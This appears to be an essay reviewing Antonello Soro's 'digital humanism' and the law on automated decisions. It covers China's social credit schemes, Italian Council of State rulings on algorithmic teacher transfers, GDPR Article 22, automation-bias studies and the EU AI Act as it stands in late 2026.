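Soro's most alarming example was China's Social Credit System. In January 2019 he said that it scored citizens on what they bought, whom they spent time with and what they posted online. A high score made services easier to use, as in a loyalty scheme, while a low one could shut people out of credit, insurance, certain professions and even welfare. The system was still voluntary, he said, but would become compulsory in 2020. He called this a "life on points" and saw it as the path to a new digital totalitarianism.

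Research describes a much less unified system. Creemers (2018), in *China's Social Credit System*, found a collection of initiatives that shared a similar logic rather than a single system of social control. Brussee (2023), in *Social Credit*, describes a fragmented, often low-tech system that mostly regulates companies. The government aimed to build the basic system by 2020, but no national score for every citizen appeared that year.

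Soro seems to have combined several different systems. Sesame Credit, an optional private score from the company behind Alipay, drew on people's purchases. Some cities ran their own points schemes. In Rongcheng, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain more by volunteering or lose some through traffic offences. The main national tools were records and blacklists. The best-known blacklist covers people who disobey a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt, and can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets.

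Part of Soro's warning still holds because of the blacklists, which penalize people in one area of life for what they did in another, even if they have no score. The "screen of shame" he described, which publicly displayed the identities of suspects and debtors, is part of the same practice. In December 2020 the central government told local authorities to keep such punishments within the law, which suggests that some had gone well beyond it. China also has mass surveillance that does not depend on social credit, particularly in Xinjiang, so the absence of a national score is little reassurance.

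Soro attributed these scenes to a regime foreign to liberal culture. Yet Mevaluate, a private group operating in Italy, planned a system closer to a "life on points" than anything the Chinese government ran nationally. It would have combined a person's criminal record, taxes, lawsuits, education and volunteering, and a contract clause could have made it hard to refuse.

### Human judges are biased too

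Soro accepted that machines can reduce errors and the misuse of discretion. Celotto gives a deliberately absurd example of such misuse, a professor who fails students with narrow foreheads or big noses because he thinks they must be stupid. A machine might well be an improvement, but Celotto adds that the problem then becomes who writes its rules.

There is serious evidence in favor of using algorithms. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) used New York City records to simulate having an algorithm decide which defendants to release before trial. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either way, it could also reduce racial disparities. These gains are simulated, and a real judge might override the algorithm or care about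 things it did not measure. But they make it hard to defend human discretion solely on the ground that humans predict well.

Human decisions can also be opaque. A judge gives reasons, but they may not be the real ones, and the judge may not know the difference. ProPublica could calculate error rates for COMPAS because the program had produced thousands of comparable scores. It is much harder to show that one judge is biased, since each judge hears relatively few cases and no two are quite the same. Garante Privacy also objected that Mevaluate's human consultants could make mistakes or take bribes.

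Soro's reply, that machines cannot replace human evaluation and democratic guarantees, is more convincing for sentencing than for forecasting. A defendant can ask a judge for mercy, or describe a change in his life that no questionnaire covers. He can also appeal, and another judge may see the case differently. If every court relied on the same score, the judge hearing the appeal would start from the score the defendant was contesting.

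## What does digital humanism ask for, and would it work?

Digital humanism (*umanesimo digitale*) is Soro's name for governing technology so that it serves the person. He used the phrase before it appeared in the book's subtitle. In *Proteggere i dati per governare la complessità* (Soro, July 2018), he called for "a new digital humanism", which developers would help bring about by writing data protection rules, precaution and respect for human dignity into their algorithms. He described algorithms as human opinions in mathematical form.

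By June 2020 the idea had become more political. Soro now used "digital humanism" for the identity he thought Europe was building through its technology laws, and he called data protection a "Constitution" for the digital world. Neither speech contains a formal definition, so the best guide to his meaning is the legal tools he kept returning to. He wanted people to be able to understand and contest automated decisions, designers to build in safeguards, governments to keep intrusive technology proportionate, and countries to agree on common rules.

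### Two other versions

A group of mostly computer scientists issued TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) in May of that year, and more than 1,000 people have signed it. Soro cannot have taken the phrase "digital humanism" from them, because he gave his speech ten months earlier. The group shares his worries about monopolies, filter bubbles and surveillance, but several of its principles concern universities, interdisciplinary research and what schools should teach.

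They are also stricter than Soro about automation. They want humans to make every decision that could affect human rights, with automated systems only supporting them. Soro asked in 2018 for a human filter "at least in the last resort", which would let a machine decide first and a person step in afterwards.

Antonio Punzi, a legal philosopher at Luiss university in Rome, thinks much writing on the subject is too gloomy. Punzi (2023) argues in *L'umanesimo digitale* that algorithms could give consumers back some control, for example by letting them check a product's ingredients, its supply chain and whether its maker obeyed the law. He would also let AI find the relevant laws and precedents for a judge and simulate possible outcomes. The judge would still make the decision and would be better able to explain it.

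Punzi and Soro agree on much. Punzi wants public authorities to guarantee the product information, and both think a search engine should show a person's current legal situation first. But Punzi has in mind a consumer who looks things up, while Soro starts with people who hand over their data without thinking. Punzi therefore relies on a large digital education campaign. Soro also said in 2020 that data protection would succeed only when it became part of everyone's culture.

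### The teacher transfers

A dispute over teachers' jobs shows how some of Soro's demands work in practice. In 2016 Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign recently hired teachers to posts around the country. Some were sent far from home even though the provinces they had chosen had vacancies. The ministry replied that the algorithm simply put its own rules into mathematical form.

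In April 2019 the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for teachers who had proved specific breaches of the law. It ruled for teachers again that December, in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472*. In that case nobody could work out how the algorithm had filled the posts, and the judges held that this alone made the procedure unlawful.

They also set conditions for any algorithm that a public body uses to make decisions. People must be able to find out that the body is using it to make decisions about them, and to understand its logic. A human must be able to check the result and confirm or overturn it. The algorithm must not discriminate, even if it is transparent and a human supervises it.

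The court understood algorithmic transparency to cover who made the algorithm, how they developed it, which data it uses and which criteria take priority. The authority must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, which releasing the code does not achieve. In 2017 a Rome court ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code, yet in late 2019 the ministry still could not explain the transfers. The Council of State also refused to let software companies claim confidentiality, because a company that supplies a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency this requires.

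Suppose a teacher finds that a colleague with fewer points got the post she wanted. She would probably learn little from the code. If the ministry explained the rule in words, she might learn that the system had filled posts for another category of teacher before it reached hers. She could then argue that this order was unlawful, or that someone had entered her points wrongly, and an official could check her claim.

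The lower court, TAR Lazio, had been more hostile to automation. In *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), it repeated its earlier reasoning that software can never fully replace an official's inquiry and judgement, however precise it becomes. This is close to Soro's view that machines cannot replace human evaluation. The Council of State disagreed and thought public bodies should generally be encouraged to automate transfers based on objective criteria, since software is faster and less exposed to an official's negligence or malice. It also saw no reason in principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions.

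In *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, Carloni places the court's conditions in a second phase of the case law, after disputes about whether an algorithm could be more than a tool and whether it could be used for discretionary decisions. The court therefore required much the same safeguards as Soro but did not share his reluctance to automate discretionary decisions.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

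The right to human intervention comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. The article protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan would normally count, but recommending a film would not.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

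The weak point is the word "solely". If an employee approves every result without checking it, the company can still say that a human decided. After Uber cut off drivers for suspected fraud, it said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

The EU Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. This would have made it hard for rejected applicants to get an explanation, because lenders often could not explain the score, and the agency that knew how it worked would not have counted as making a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

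The same Court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court said that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It might be enough to tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

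### Do people correct the machine?

A right to human intervention is worth little if the human simply approves what the machine has done. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

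In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues report an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. The participants followed a discriminatory system as readily as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

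There is similar evidence from real offices. Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. It is hard to believe that the program was right in more than 99% of cases.

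People do not always defer to machines, though. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff, who also had the caller's account and other records, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones.

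Overriding an algorithm can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and they seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

These studies mostly examine routine checking, whereas Article 22 lets a person contest a decision and give the reviewer something new to consider. A bank employee who learns that the unpaid debt belongs to someone else with the same name has a good chance of correcting the decision, much better than that of an employee who approves hundreds of results a day. The right to contest is therefore probably more valuable than having a human sign off on every decision, though it helps only people who know about the decision and have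 the time and confidence to challenge it.

### Who designs the safeguards?

Soro also wanted protection to begin when systems are designed, before there is any decision to contest. Fabozzi quotes the book's proposal for "inscribing" safeguards for users in the technologies themselves. This is data protection by design, which Article 25 of the GDPR already requires.

Article 25 requires an organisation to take measures such as pseudonymisation, which can mean replacing names with codes, both when it plans how to use personal data and while it uses them. By default it may process only the data it needs for each purpose, and it must not expose them to an indefinite number of people unless the individual chooses this. A new social network profile should therefore not be open to everyone from the start. The organisation can take cost and risk into account, so people can disagree widely about how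 much it must do.

The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which is often not the one that wrote the software. A school may have to answer for a program it bought and cannot alter. In an April 2026 note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed extending Article 25 to processors, the companies that handle data on someone else's behalf. This would cover many software suppliers, but not those that sell a program without handling the data.

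Fabozzi objects that building safeguards into technology could give the platforms even more power. He compares it to asking social networks to separate fake news from truth. He also mentions a Facebook programme in Australia that invited users to send in nude photographs of themselves so that its software could block the same images if somebody else posted them. The programme might have worked, but it required people to trust Facebook with the pictures they most feared losing control over. Facebook suspended it after protests.

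Contact tracing in 2020 made Fabozzi's point much stronger. Soro had asked that any Italian system trace "contacts, not people". Italy's app, Immuni, used a framework developed by Apple and Google that kept the record of encounters on users' phones rather than on a central server. This was a good example of data protection by design. But the French government preferred a central server, and when it asked Apple to relax the Bluetooth restrictions that kept its app from working properly in the background, Apple refused. That may have been better for privacy, but it meant a private company had overruled an elected government on a public health measure.

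Soro gave a partial answer to Fabozzi in his June 2020 speech. He wanted platforms to take more responsibility, but said that public authorities must have the last word on fundamental rights. One of his models was the procedure for cyberbullying. A child over 14 or a parent first asks the site to remove the material. If the site has not removed it within 48 hours, they can turn to the Garante, which has another 48 hours to act. This lets the platform deal with easy cases quickly, while the Garante can still step in if the platform refuses.

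This works for a dispute about a particular photograph or article. It is much less useful against a design that affects everyone before anyone has complained. The Garante had no comparable procedure for overruling Apple's Bluetooth settings. In the same speech, Soro suggested technical tools to warn users about unreliable content according to "objective criteria". He did not say who would choose the criteria, which was the question that worried Fabozzi.

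### Pausing facial recognition

Some systems may be too intrusive even if they are well designed. In January 2020 a leaked draft showed that the European Commission was considering a ban of three to five years on facial recognition in public places. Soro welcomed the idea as a far-sighted use of the precautionary principle, but the Commission dropped it the following month.

Soro did not think facial recognition was always wrong. With limits and safeguards, he said, it could sometimes do what other methods could hardly achieve. He was more worried about everyday uses that merely save people time. These could start a "slippery slope", in which people stop noticing how invasive the technology is and gradually accept the loss of freedom. Slippery slope arguments often fail to explain why one step should lead to the next. Soro's explanation is habit, which is plausible, but he gave no evidence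 for it.

Soro also wanted a national law to set limits on any police use of facial recognition, because some local authorities had already started their own projects. In December 2021, after he had left office, Parliament suspended facial recognition cameras in public places until the end of 2023, with exceptions for the police and courts. It later extended the suspension to the end of 2025.

Since February 2025, the EU's 2024 AI Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding abduction victims and preventing terrorist attacks. This is closer to Soro's proportionality than to a complete ban, and its effect depends largely on how widely the authorities interpret the exceptions.

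### Rules beyond borders

National rules have a weakness online, because harmful material that a site removes in Italy may remain visible everywhere else. Soro thought it was futile to protect a person's dignity in only one country. In 2018 he hoped that the GDPR's application to foreign companies would lead other countries to adopt similar laws, and eventually to universal recognition of data protection as a fundamental right. By 2020 he wanted the international community to aim for common rules.

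Soro found some support in two rulings of the EU Court of Justice from autumn 2019. In one, the Court allowed national judges to order the worldwide removal of content equivalent to material already found illegal. In the other, it held that EU law does not require Google to delist pages worldwide, but does not forbid authorities from ordering it in a particular case.

Worldwide removal orders are risky without agreement on what is illegal. If an Italian court can remove an insult everywhere, a government that treats criticism as an insult can claim the same power. Soro suggested that online anonymity should be "truly reversible". This would help victims of abuse identify the people responsible, but it could also help governments identify dissidents, and somebody would have to keep records of users' identities. Soro admitted that any such solution had difficulties and would be useless without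 international agreement.

### The law in late 2026

The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and the organisation using the system must give them the necessary training and authority. The mammography experiment suggests that awareness alone will not be enough, since even very experienced readers followed many wrong suggestions.

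Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council agreed in May to postpone them, after failing to agree in April. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys.

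Article 22 has not changed, but it might. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of GDPR amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council's April note restored the prohibition but clarified that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for a bank to automate its loan decisions.

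The April draft left out a proposed article confirming that companies may use personal data for AI on the basis of their "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. But the position that governments agreed on 21 October contains such an article, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Parliament probably won't settle its own position until February 2027, and then it must negotiate with the governments.

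Italy has put some of the Council of State's reasoning into legislation. The 2023 public contracts code applies the Council's conditions on transparency, human involvement and non-discrimination to automated procurement. The AI law of September 2025 allows public bodies to use AI only to support a human decision-maker, who remains responsible. It also requires judges to interpret the law, assess the facts and evidence, and decide cases themselves. The AI law is closer to the Vienna Manifesto than to a human filter of last resort, but an official who signs whatever the system suggests could still claim to have made the decision.
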